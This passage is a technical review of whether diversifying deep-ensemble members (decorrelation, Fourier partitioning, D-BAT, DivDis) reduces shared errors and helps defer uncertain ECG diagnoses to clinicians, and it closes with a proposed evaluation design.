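Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 image classifiers. They paired one standard network with others and, for each pair, counted the photographs that only one network classified correctly. Nearly all the paired networks were 74% to 78% accurate, so the count mostly reflected how far their errors overlapped. The overlap was greatest when the two networks differed only in their random starting weights. It was progressively smaller when they differed in training settings, design, training objective and training data, in that order.

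The members of a plain ensemble differ only in their starting weights, so they belong to the group that shares the most errors. The images were ordinary photographs that had not been adversarially altered, which supports the idea that shared errors are a general problem.

When Barandas and colleagues tested at new hospitals, averaging 15 networks helped only a little, which is consistent with this. However, labelling rules caused part of the performance loss there, and they would lower any network's score, whatever features it used.

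Noise can also cause shared errors by hiding the sign that a diagnosis depends on. Suppose three members all misread the same 30% of a set of noisy recordings, and two thirds of those no longer show the sign. No choice of features could correct the errors on these unreadable recordings, which make up 20% of the set. Diversification can only make the members err on different recordings within the other 80%, where each member errs one time in eight. If those errors became fully independent, all three members would still be wrong on 20.2% of the set, compared with 30% before.

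Venton and colleagues compared a network given scalograms of the ECG with one given attractor images, which leave out baseline wander by construction. Electrode movement, which produces noise that looks like a heartbeat, lowered the F1 score of both networks, but about twice as much with attractor images. These are overall scores, so they do not show whether the two networks erred on the same recordings.

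Members of a plain ensemble do not always make the same errors, even under attack. In the first version of their preprint, Wiedeman and Wang attacked one of three members with smooth changes at the lowest strength. At least two members still gave the right diagnosis in nearly 80% of cases, and the members failed together only when the attack was much stronger. Under mild noise, the members may likewise share few errors, which would leave little for diversification to remove.

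### What the attack results say about sharing

The same preprint has the most direct evidence that diversification reduces joint failure. Under the strongest smooth attack on one member, all three members were wrong on 22.8% of recordings with both methods combined, compared with 78.3% for the plain ensemble.

That is a large difference, but it does not show that the members' errors became less related. If the attacked member was always wrong, the other two would both be wrong on about 23% of recordings if each erred on 48% independently, or if each erred on only 23% but always on the same recordings. In the second case, the training would have made each member harder to fool without making them fail on different recordings. Each member's own error rate is needed, along with the joint rate, to distinguish these cases.

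Wiedeman and Wang also measured how strongly the members' features were correlated. Decorrelation lowered the correlations, as intended. Fourier partitioning left them about as high as in the plain ensemble, but it also made attacks transfer less often, so members can fail separately without having weakly correlated features. This may be because a tall, sharp QRS complex puts energy into both low and high frequencies. Two members with separate bands can then compute closely related features from the same heartbeat, while a 50 Hz hum disturbs only one of them.

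Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues pooled the features of two networks, ranked them by a measure of diversity, and counted how many they needed to reach 76% accuracy. On average, they needed 2,304 features when the networks differed only in their starting weights, 1,392 when the designs differed and 512 when the training data differed. Decorrelated ECG networks share their training data, their design and most of their training objective, so they are probably nearer the redundant end of this range, though a study of photographs cannot establish where.

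Wiedeman and Wang suspect that the task matters because a twelve-lead input gives the members more unstable points in common, which the penalty then has to separate. If so, diversifying the members is harder on the standard hospital ECG, which has twelve leads, than on recordings with fewer leads.

### Decorrelated features can still move together

The decorrelation penalty applies to training recordings, but the members' behavior in noise depends on how their features change when a recording is disturbed. Features that are decorrelated on the training recordings can still change in similar ways under noise.

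Take two measurements from each ECG, *a* and *b*, which vary independently across the training data with variances of 1 and 4. They might be the heights of the QRS complex and the T wave in suitable units. One member's feature is *a* + *b*/2 and the other's is *a* − *b*/2. Their covariance on the training data is

Var(*a*) − Var(*b*)/4 = 1 − 1 = 0.

The penalty would be at its minimum, because neither feature linearly predicts the other. If independent noise with variance σ² is then added to each measurement, the changes in the two features have a covariance of σ² − σ²/4 = 0.75σ², and each has a variance of 1.25σ², so their correlation is 0.6. If the noise affects only *a*, both features change by the same amount and the correlation is 1.

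The features looked unrelated because both members use *a* in the same way and *b* in opposite ways, and the natural spread of *a* and *b* in the training data happened to make these two relations cancel out. They no longer cancel in noise with a different spread. In general, for two features that are linear in the input, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, training brings *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ close to zero, where Σ is the covariance of the training recordings. In noise, the relation between the features depends on *w*₁ᵀN*w*₂ instead, where N is the covariance of the noise. Training guarantees that this is also close to zero only if N is proportional to Σ.

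The cancellation can also fail at a new hospital. If *b* had a variance of 1 among its patients, the covariance of the two features would be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, even without noise.

The guarantee is weaker still for real networks, which are not linear, because the penalty does not measure nonlinear relations between features, even on the training data. The published correlations also come from the training recordings, which the networks fit closely. Features that are nearly uncorrelated there could be more related on new patients, even patients from the same source.

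Attacks provide the main evidence that the effect of decorrelation can persist beyond clean recordings. Attacked recordings are unlike the training data, and on PhysioNet, decorrelation made attacks on one member transfer less often. The benefit was not reliable, since decorrelation alone made the ensemble less accurate under attack on CPSC. Attack results also provide little evidence about whether two members share a sensitivity to electrode motion, because an attack changes a recording in a direction chosen to mislead one particular member, while a loose electrode changes it in a direction unrelated to any member.

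### Which members each kind of noise reaches

Fourier partitioning has an advantage here because a filter removes the same frequencies from every recording, familiar or not, so its separation does not depend on the training data.

The filters determine how complete the separation is. Complementary filters like Wiedeman and Wang's can each pass part of the signal at the same frequency. If they passed 60% and 40% of mains hum, for instance, 1 millivolt of hum would reach the two filtered members as 0.6 and 0.4 millivolts, and every member would receive some of it.

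The method can help most if the filters do not overlap. For example, with an assumed boundary of 10 Hz, one filtered member would receive only the frequencies below it, the other only those above it, and the remaining member the full signal.

| Disturbance | Full signal | Below 10 Hz | Above 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline wander | Disturbed | Disturbed | Spared |
| Electrode motion | Disturbed | Disturbed | Mostly spared |
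| Muscle activity | Disturbed | Mostly spared | Disturbed |
| Mains interference | Disturbed | Spared | Disturbed |
| White noise | Disturbed | Slightly disturbed | Disturbed |
| Missing segment | Disturbed | Disturbed | Disturbed |
| Wrong voltage scale | Disturbed | Disturbed | Disturbed |

Electrode motion still affects the high-frequency member slightly, because a sudden jump in voltage contains some energy at every frequency. A filtered member is unaffected by noise only if the noise lies entirely within the band that the filter removes. If each filter passed several narrow bands instead of one wide one, muscle noise would reach all three members, as would almost every other kind of noise except mains hum.

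White noise affects every member, but some much more than others. The PhysioNet recordings have 300 measurements a second and can contain frequencies up to 150 Hz, so only 7% of the noise power falls below 10 Hz. If 70% of the heartbeat's power falls below 10 Hz, then at an overall signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the low-frequency member works at about 10 dB and the high-frequency member at about −5 dB. An ensemble could gain a good deal from this difference, but the gain would come from removing high frequencies, which a hospital could do more simply by filtering the input to every member of a plain ensemble.

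### Two disturbed members against one

In the narrow-band cases, noise disturbs two of the three members. On a two-class task, suppose that the disturbed members give the wrong class a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it 0.1. The average is 0.63, so the ensemble is still wrong despite the partitioning. The total uncertainty is 0.657 nats, of which 0.325 is aleatoric and 0.33 is epistemic. If the noise had moved all three members to 0.9, the epistemic uncertainty would be 0, and the disagreement that partitioning provides as a sign of a possible error would be absent.

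The spared member can correct the ensemble's answer only if the other two give the wrong class a low enough probability. If each of them gives it a probability *q* and the spared member gives it *p*, the ensemble is right only if 2*q* + *p* is below 1.5. With *p* at 0.1, *q* has to be below 0.70. Even if *p* is 0, the ensemble is wrong once *q* passes 0.75.

This fits Wiedeman and Wang's finding that, under attack, partitioning improved the uncertainty estimates but not the accuracy. It also suggests a different design, in which three members each receive only a separate third of the spectrum. Narrow-band noise would then disturb only one of them. If that member gave the wrong class a probability of 0.9 and the other two gave it 0.1, the average would be 0.37 and the ensemble would still choose the right class. The epistemic uncertainty would again be 0.33 nats. The drawback is that every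 member would have to diagnose from part of the signal.

A weak member can still improve an ensemble. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a network that was 76.2% accurate with a very differently trained one that was only 63.3% accurate, and the pair reached 77.7%. They attributed such gains to confidence. When only one of two very differently trained networks was right, it tended to be the more confident one, so its prediction determined the average. They did not see this pattern in networks that differed only in their starting weights. A filtered ECG member could help in the same way if noise makes the disturbed members less confident, but noise that resembles a real heartbeat may make them confident instead.

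A worse problem is that the spared member may lack the sign that the diagnosis needs. ST depression is a slow feature of the trace, and baseline wander can imitate or hide it. In the example, wander disturbs the two members that can detect ST depression and spares the one that cannot, so the spared member's vote would be close to a guess. Partitioning works better for atrial fibrillation, because the high-frequency member still receives the sharp edges of the QRS complexes and can time the beats. It should therefore help more with rhythm diagnoses than with those that depend on the shape of slow waves.

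### Trading one frequency band for another

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) inspired Fourier partitioning. Its networks classified photographs from the large ImageNet collection with over 30% accuracy when severe filtering left only blobs of colour. They reached 50% from high-frequency detail that people can barely see.

Yin and colleagues then asked why methods that protect networks against some corruptions make them more vulnerable to others. They added noise of a single frequency to each image, measured the error rate, and repeated this across the spectrum. On small photographs, an ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with Gaussian noise both made networks much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones. When the added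 noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

This is an argument for giving ensemble members different frequency bands. If one network can only shift its weakness from one part of the spectrum to another, several networks with weaknesses in different parts might compensate for each other's errors.

But the study also tested networks that received filtered images, which is close to what partitioned members receive. A filter that removed high frequencies helped with noise and blur but hurt with fog and low contrast, as the frequency account predicts. A filter that removed low frequencies lowered accuracy on clean images and on every type of corruption, though by less on the low-frequency ones. This filter seems to have removed more useful information than interference. In an ECG ensemble, a member whose frequency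 band excludes the noise could likewise be less accurate than an unfiltered member that receives it.

Another experiment by Yin and colleagues shows that the effect of a disturbance depends on more than its frequencies. They trained a network on images with random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, as expected, but was less accurate than an ordinary network on foggy images, at 90.9% against 96.1% for the mildest fog and 46.3% against 74.3% for the most severe. Fog and the artificial noise occupied the same frequencies but differed in structure. Electrode motion and baseline wander also have structure, so a table of frequency bands can show which members a disturbance reaches but not how much it harms them.

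Yin and colleagues also found that one network trained with a varied mix of image alterations did better on nearly all corruptions. This strengthens the case for including a plain ensemble trained on several kinds of noise in any ECG comparison.

Later image work offers a way to check whether members differ. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measure which frequencies affect a network's output most, using the Fourier transform of the output's gradient with respect to the input. They found that these frequencies depend on the dataset, training method and network design. Members of a plain ensemble share all three, so they are probably sensitive to the same frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues also used a training penalty to change these sensitivities, and report better accuracy on robustness tests. Such a penalty could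 make each ECG member sensitive to different frequencies while still giving it the whole recording. Unlike a filter, it would not guarantee that these differences hold on recordings unlike the training data.

### Counting shared errors in noise

A direct test would run every member on the same noisy recordings and count how often they err together. The simplest count, the share of recordings that only one of two members gets right, is misleading because noise can raise it, making the members look more diverse, even when their errors are no more independent than before. Two members with independent errors and 85% accuracy differ in this way on 25.5% of recordings. If noise lowers both to 60% accuracy and their errors stay independent, they differ on 48%.

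Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing networks of similar accuracy. A noise test cannot, but it can use a measure called error consistency, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here, two members agree on a recording when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each member is 85% accurate on clean recordings and 60% accurate on noisy ones, and exactly one of them is right on 12.75% of the clean recordings and 24% of the noisy ones. They then agree on 87.25% of clean recordings and 76% of noisy ones, compared with 74.5% and 52% expected by chance. In both cases κ is 0.5, so the overlap in their errors, corrected for chance, has not changed. If diversification works in noise, κ should be lower for the diversified ensemble than for the plain one at the same noise level.

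With more than two classes, the count of joint errors should also separate recordings on which members give the same wrong diagnosis from those on which they give different wrong diagnoses, because only different diagnoses guarantee some disagreement. Unreadable recordings should be counted separately, since they raise κ for every ensemble.

Most of what such a test needs already exists. The code for Wiedeman and Wang's study, *dna ecg*, includes the training scripts and a separate file for the filters, so another team could retrain the ensembles, move the band boundaries and replace the attacks with recorded noise.

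## Does disagreement among diversified members reveal errors?

If the members of an ensemble err on different recordings, they will disagree more often. The extra disagreement helps with deferral only if it occurs mainly on recordings that the ensemble gets wrong. The members must also stay accurate, because an ensemble of poor classifiers makes more errors that deferral has to catch.

Suppose an ensemble misclassifies 200 of 1,000 recordings, and a hospital defers to a clinician those on which the members disagree strongly. With a plain ensemble, the hospital defers 100 of the misclassified recordings and 80 of the others. With a diversified ensemble that makes the same 200 errors, it defers 120 of the misclassified recordings and 200 of the others. The clinician reads 140 more recordings and finds 20 more errors. Choosing 140 recordings at random from the 820 that the plain ensemble did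 not defer would find about 17. In this example, diversification adds a lot of disagreement but very little information about which recordings are misclassified.

### How disagreement affects the average

The ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995, relates an ensemble's error to its members' errors. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, give a version for classifiers. Let pₖ be the probability that member k assigns to the true class, and p̄ the average over all K members. Then

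(1 − p̄)² = (1/K) Σ (1 − pₖ)² − (1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)².

The squared error of an ensemble's average prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. This holds for every recording because the members' deviations from their average prediction add up to zero. The table shows three cases.

| Members' probabilities of the true class | Average | Members' mean error | Variance | Error of the average |
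|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.105 | 0.034 | 0.071 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.247 | 0.087 | 0.160 |

The members in the middle row are slightly worse on average than those in the top row, but their larger variance more than offsets the added error. In the bottom row the variance is larger still, but the ensemble does worse because one member is badly wrong. Diversification therefore improves the ensemble only if it increases the variance by more than it increases the members' average error.

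The formula also shows why disagreement does not always indicate error. Because the variance is subtracted, among recordings with the same mean member error, the average is most accurate where the members disagree most. More disagreement indicates a larger ensemble error only if the members' mean error tends to rise by more than the variance does. From the top row to the bottom row, member error rises by 0.157 and variance by 0.087, so the row with more disagreement has the worse answer. Between the top and middle rows, the row with more disagreement has the better answer.

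### Plain ensembles on shifted data

Plain ensembles owe much of their reputation to a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* According to Abe and colleagues, ensembles were less overconfident and lost less accuracy on shifted data than other methods. A recent survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still judges other methods by how close they come to plain ensembles on such tests.

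*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) gives newer figures for a plain ensemble on small photographs in ten classes, averaged over five training runs.

| | Clean photographs | Most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 57.5% |
| ECE | 0.007 | 0.206 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.136 | 0.593 |
| Epistemic uncertainty (disagreement) | 0.037 | 0.176 |

The ensemble did better than a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and a batch ensemble, but its calibration error still rose about thirtyfold. Disagreement among members rose almost fivefold, but total uncertainty rose nearly as much, so the share due to disagreement only grew from 27% to 30%. Most of the added uncertainty came from individual members becoming less certain.

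To examine this pattern, Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles of five networks on the same small photographs and three ensembles on ImageNet. They then compared disagreement on familiar and shifted images for which the members' individual uncertainty was, on average, the same. Disagreement was nearly the same on both, with differences of a few percentage points at most or too small to distinguish from chance. It had risen on shifted data overall only because more of those images made the individual members uncertain.

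This suggests that a plain ensemble's disagreement may add little to its members' own probabilities when deciding which cases to defer. The evidence is only indirect, because the test compared familiar with shifted images rather than right with wrong answers. The shifted images also all belonged to known classes, so the result does not cover unseen diseases.

The same study compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of similar overall performance. Compared with a single small network, the ensemble and the larger network improved most on largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. The accuracy of ensembles on shifted data was about what their accuracy on familiar data predicted, as it was for single networks. Ensembles that mixed different network designs did no better in this respect. An ECG study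 that credits diversity with an improvement would therefore need to show that a larger single network does not give the same benefit.

### Rewarding disagreement on the training data

The simplest way to increase disagreement is to reward it during training. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets with four such rewards, which they could also reverse to discourage disagreement. One reward was the members' mutual information, which Wiedeman and Wang use as their uncertainty score.

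The effect of encouraging disagreement depended on network size. It improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. With large networks, it made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and had no clear effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% with no reward for disagreement to 70.2% with the strongest reward. Discouraging disagreement did no harm in about three quarters of the large-network ensembles. Calibration followed the same pattern, as did accuracy on a newly collected set of test photographs.

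Abe and colleagues explain this by noting that the added disagreement also affects confident, correct predictions, which large networks make often. If three members all give the right class a probability of 0.99, they can disagree only if at least one gets worse. Lowering one member to 0.5 reduces the average to 0.83. Training cannot restrict the added disagreement to future errors, since that would require knowing in advance which answers will be wrong.

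The team looked at the test images on which diversified ensembles disagreed most. A plain ensemble would have classified most of these images correctly, and the share it would have got right grew as the reward got stronger.

This means more false alarms at a fixed threshold, but it doesn't show whether disagreement has become worse at ranking errors above correct predictions. If diversification raises disagreement on every image, a higher threshold might restore the previous balance between false alarms and missed errors. A plain ensemble that is 95% accurate will also be right on most images in almost any large group. An AUROC for error detection would answer the question, but the study's main measures are accuracy, calibration and probability scores.

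The study also leaves out methods such as decorrelation, which diversify features instead of predictions. Two ECG networks with different features can still both give a clear case of atrial fibrillation a probability of 0.99. Decorrelation could therefore avoid some of the harm. However, on clean CPSC recordings, Wiedeman and Wang's combined methods also raised uncertainty more for right answers than for wrong ones.

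It is hard to predict whether ECG ensembles would behave like the small or the large networks. They are about 80% accurate, so they make more errors that diversification could help with than a 95% accurate network does. But the ImageNet ensembles were only 71% accurate and still gained nothing from diversification.

### Disagreement on unlabelled data from elsewhere

Another approach is to train members to agree on the training data and disagree on other data. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues argue in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that networks tend to learn the simplest feature that works, even when other features predict the answer equally well. Every member of a plain ensemble can therefore rely on the same shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn cite a medical example in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it,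 so a network can learn to detect the drain and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains one network normally. It then trains another to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the existing one on unlabelled data from a different source. For two classes, with probabilities p and q of atrial fibrillation from the two networks, the penalty on each unlabelled recording is

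−ln[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

The penalty is 1.71 if both networks output 0.9, and 0.20 if one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the first network detects the drain, the second could not keep the penalty low by detecting it too, so it would have to find another sign of the disease. Pagliardini and colleagues report that the method reduced reliance on shortcuts and improved both uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

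But the penalty also applies to unlabelled recordings that the existing network classifies correctly. If the unlabelled ECGs come from a new hospital and the network classifies most of them correctly, training pushes another member towards wrong answers on those ECGs. That is acceptable for unseen diseases, where every available answer is wrong, but for ordinary patients it could raise disagreement on recordings that should not need a clinician.

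The loss also has to produce the intended disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines a related loss used to detect harmful shifts and finds it inconsistent, meaning that even minimising it perfectly does not guarantee the largest possible disagreement.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses one network with several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction. DivDis trains the heads to make predictions on unlabelled target data that are as close to statistically independent as possible. They prefer independence to disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree completely while using the same features.

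Independent heads cannot all be accurate on the target data. On a balanced two-class task, two heads that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 80% of cases, whereas independent heads would agree on only half. DivDis therefore keeps only one head. It usually uses the labels of the 16 target examples on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

This improved accuracy in the worst-performing group by over 15% on a bird-classification task in which the background is a misleading clue. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, DivDis also outperformed earlier methods that use unlabelled data. These results show that disagreement can reveal which examples are worth labelling. They provide little evidence about deferral, because the selected head has no other members left to disagree with.

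### Disagreement on difficult training examples

A hospital buying an ECG model has no unlabelled recordings of a disease that nobody expects. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, therefore encourage members to disagree on the training examples that are hardest for the ensemble. This requires no data beyond the training set and, in principle, directs the disagreement towards likely errors.

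The ensembles tested on ImageNet had five members, which shared a large pretrained network and differed only in their last two layers. The uncertainty score takes the highest probability that any member gives to each class and sums these over all classes. The score is 1 if all members give the same class a probability of 1, and 5 if each member gives a different class a probability of 1.

The table gives clean accuracy and the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of unfamiliar image from ordinary test photographs. The first three rows use the highest averaged class probability as the score, and the others use the new score. D-BAT and DivDis were trained on unlabelled images of familiar objects in unusual styles.

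| Method | Clean accuracy | Mild corruption | Severe corruption | Unseen classes (iNaturalist) | Unseen classes (OpenImages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 85.4% | 0.615 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Plain ensemble | 85.5% | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble with varied training settings | 85.5% | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| DivDis | 85.2% | 0.600 | 0.851 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
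| D-BAT | 85.2% | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| Rubinstein, best for corruption | 1.0% | 0.681 | 0.894 | – | – |
| Rubinstein, best for unseen classes | 82.9% | – | – | 0.977 | 0.941 |

The version that detected corruption best classified only 1% of clean photographs correctly. Its five members gave five different answers to almost every clean photograph and disagreed only slightly more on corrupted ones. The average disagreement score was 3.98 on clean images and 4.46 on severely corrupted ones. A hospital using this version to detect corruption would need a separate model for diagnosis.

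The version for unseen classes is more usable, but it made about 26 more errors per 1,000 clean photographs than the plain ensemble. D-BAT and DivDis did almost as well on unseen classes with hardly any loss of accuracy, but both did worse than a plain ensemble on mild corruption. Varying the training settings, such as the learning rate, improved detection in all four tests without lowering accuracy.

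If ECG ensembles behave the same way, diversification would be more likely to help with unseen diseases than with mild noise. However, the gains are small, and the figures in the last two rows are optimistic because Rubinstein and colleagues selected those versions by their results on the same detection tests. They also measured detection of unfamiliar images, many of which a classifier may still label correctly, so the results do not show whether the members disagreed more on errors.

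Diversification improved accuracy on difficult images. On photographs that other researchers had collected because networks misclassify them, accuracy rose from 37.9% for a single network to 43.0% for the diversified ensemble. On severely corrupted photographs, it rose from 38.5% to 40.6%.

### Raising uncertainty only where predictions get worse

The range of plausible weights in a Bayesian neural network usually depends only on the training data. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make it depend on the new input too, so that it can widen when the input is unfamiliar. To learn how much to widen it, they draw many small random samples from the training data. The makeup of these samples differs by chance, so they can serve as examples of shifted data, and the method needs no recordings from another source.

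Their point that a shift matters only if it makes predictions worse applies to diversified ensembles too. Suppose a model diagnoses bundle branch block from the width of the QRS complex, with a boundary at 120 milliseconds. If all its training patients had widths between 110 and 130, it has learned the boundary well and can safely classify a patient at 160. If its training patients had widths only near 80 or 160, the data don't show where between them the boundary lies, so the model should be uncertain about a patient at 120. A score that measured only distance from the training data could flag both patients.

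Slavutsky and Blei report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on shifted data. Their framework covers shifts in the inputs, but not unseen diseases or different labelling rules. An ECG study of diversification could still include it as a competing method, since it has the same aim as diversification and also uses only the original training data.

### What this means for ECG ensembles

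The methods differ in the data they use to make members differ.

| Method | Where members must differ | Data beyond the labelled training set |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for disagreement | Predictions on training examples | None |
| D-BAT | Predictions on data from elsewhere | Unlabelled data from another source |
| DivDis | Predictions on target data | Unlabelled target data, then usually a few labels |
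| Rubinstein and colleagues | Predictions on hard training examples | None |
| Decorrelation | Features on training recordings | None |
| Fourier partitioning | Frequencies in the input | None |

Wiedeman and Wang's methods are easy to use because they need no extra data, but this also means they have no information about the noise or patients in future recordings. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* gives a reason they might still work. Two networks can give the same answers on the training data while having very different internal features, and such networks may disagree on new kinds of input. Ideally, they would agree confidently on familiar recordings and disagree on others, but this possible benefit has not been measured for ECGs.

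Wiedeman and Wang did not test whether disagreement among diversified members reveals errors. The closest ECG equivalent, the bootstrap ensemble of Barandas and colleagues, did no better than a plain ensemble at other hospitals. The image studies cannot replace a direct test because they mostly diversified members in other ways, and they measured accuracy or the detection of unfamiliar images more often than the detection of errors.

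### A test that would decide the matter

A direct test would compare five kinds of three-member ensemble: plain, bootstrap, decorrelated, Fourier-partitioned, and both decorrelated and Fourier-partitioned. A fair comparison in noise would require training one version of each kind on clean recordings and another with added noise. Including a single network with about as many weights as a whole ensemble would show whether size alone explains any gain.

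Each kind of ensemble also needs several training runs. If the AUROC for finding errors varied between runs as much as Wang and Lu's AUROC for diagnosis did (a standard deviation of 0.006), five runs of each kind would be enough to estimate the difference between two kinds to within about 0.009. The ten versions would then require 150 networks. Training them at six hours each, as in Wiedeman and Wang's study, would take 900 hours, or a little over five weeks on one machine. The choice of test patients may affect the results more than the starting weights do, so the analysis should resample patients and compare all ensembles on the same patients each time.

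The test recordings would fall into three groups:

- **Noise:** clean recordings with recorded electrode and muscle noise, from excerpts that the training data did not include. Clinicians would mark unreadable traces, which the analysis would score separately.
- **New hospitals:** recordings from at least two hospitals outside the training data, with matching definitions of each diagnosis.
- **Unseen diseases:** recordings of a disease withheld from training, compared with familiar ones from the same hospital. Each disease would take its turn as the withheld one.

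The researchers would set each ensemble's deferral threshold on clean recordings held out from training, for example so that it defers 15% of them. They would then keep the threshold fixed to show how the clinician's workload would change in practice. They should also compare the ensembles when each defers the same number of recordings, since an ensemble can catch more errors just by deferring more.

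Comparing how well uncertainty detects errors can mislead when the ensembles differ in accuracy. Suppose one ensemble makes 100 errors in 1,000 recordings, and its uncertainty detects them with an AUROC of 0.70. A second ensemble makes the same 100 errors, detected equally well, and 100 more that its uncertainty detects with an AUROC of 0.95. Its overall AUROC is about 0.83, higher than the first ensemble's even though it makes twice as many errors, because the additional errors are easier to detect. To avoid this, the researchers could save each ensemble at several stages of training and compare versions that are equally accurate in the condition being tested. They should also report the fully trained versions, since a hospital would use those.

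A further comparison would show whether any improvement comes from disagreement. Following Abe and colleagues, the researchers could compare right and wrong answers on which the individual members were equally uncertain. If diversification works as intended, the members should still disagree more on the wrong answers, and the difference should be larger than in a plain ensemble.

### Which results would confirm or refute the hypothesis

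The researchers should decide beforehand how large a benefit would matter to a hospital. They might require at least ten fewer undetected errors per 1,000 recordings than with the best plain ensemble, at the same number of deferrals. A 95% confidence interval for the reduction that lay entirely above ten would confirm a useful benefit in that condition, and one entirely below ten would refute it. If the interval included ten, the question would remain open and the researchers would need more test patients.

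| Condition | Would support diversification | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Fewer errors remain than with a plain ensemble trained on noise | The advantage disappears once the plain ensemble trains on noise |
| New hospitals | Disagreement rises mainly on misread recordings | Deferrals rise, but the ranking of errors does not improve |
| Unseen diseases | The ensemble defers more of them at the same rate of false alarms | The gain appears only when the disease and the hospital change together |

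Whether disagreement reveals errors could depend on the condition and the method. For example, Fourier partitioning might help with mains hum but not with an unseen disease, while decorrelation might do the reverse. Success in one condition would therefore confirm Wiedeman and Wang's hypothesis only for that condition.

A diversified ensemble could also leave fewer errors for reasons other than its members' disagreement. If the members' average entropy predicted errors as well as their disagreement did, the benefit would come from better individual members or from averaging their predictions. A hospital could still use such an ensemble, but it should use total uncertainty to decide which patients to defer, instead of the epistemic score that Wiedeman and Wang chose.
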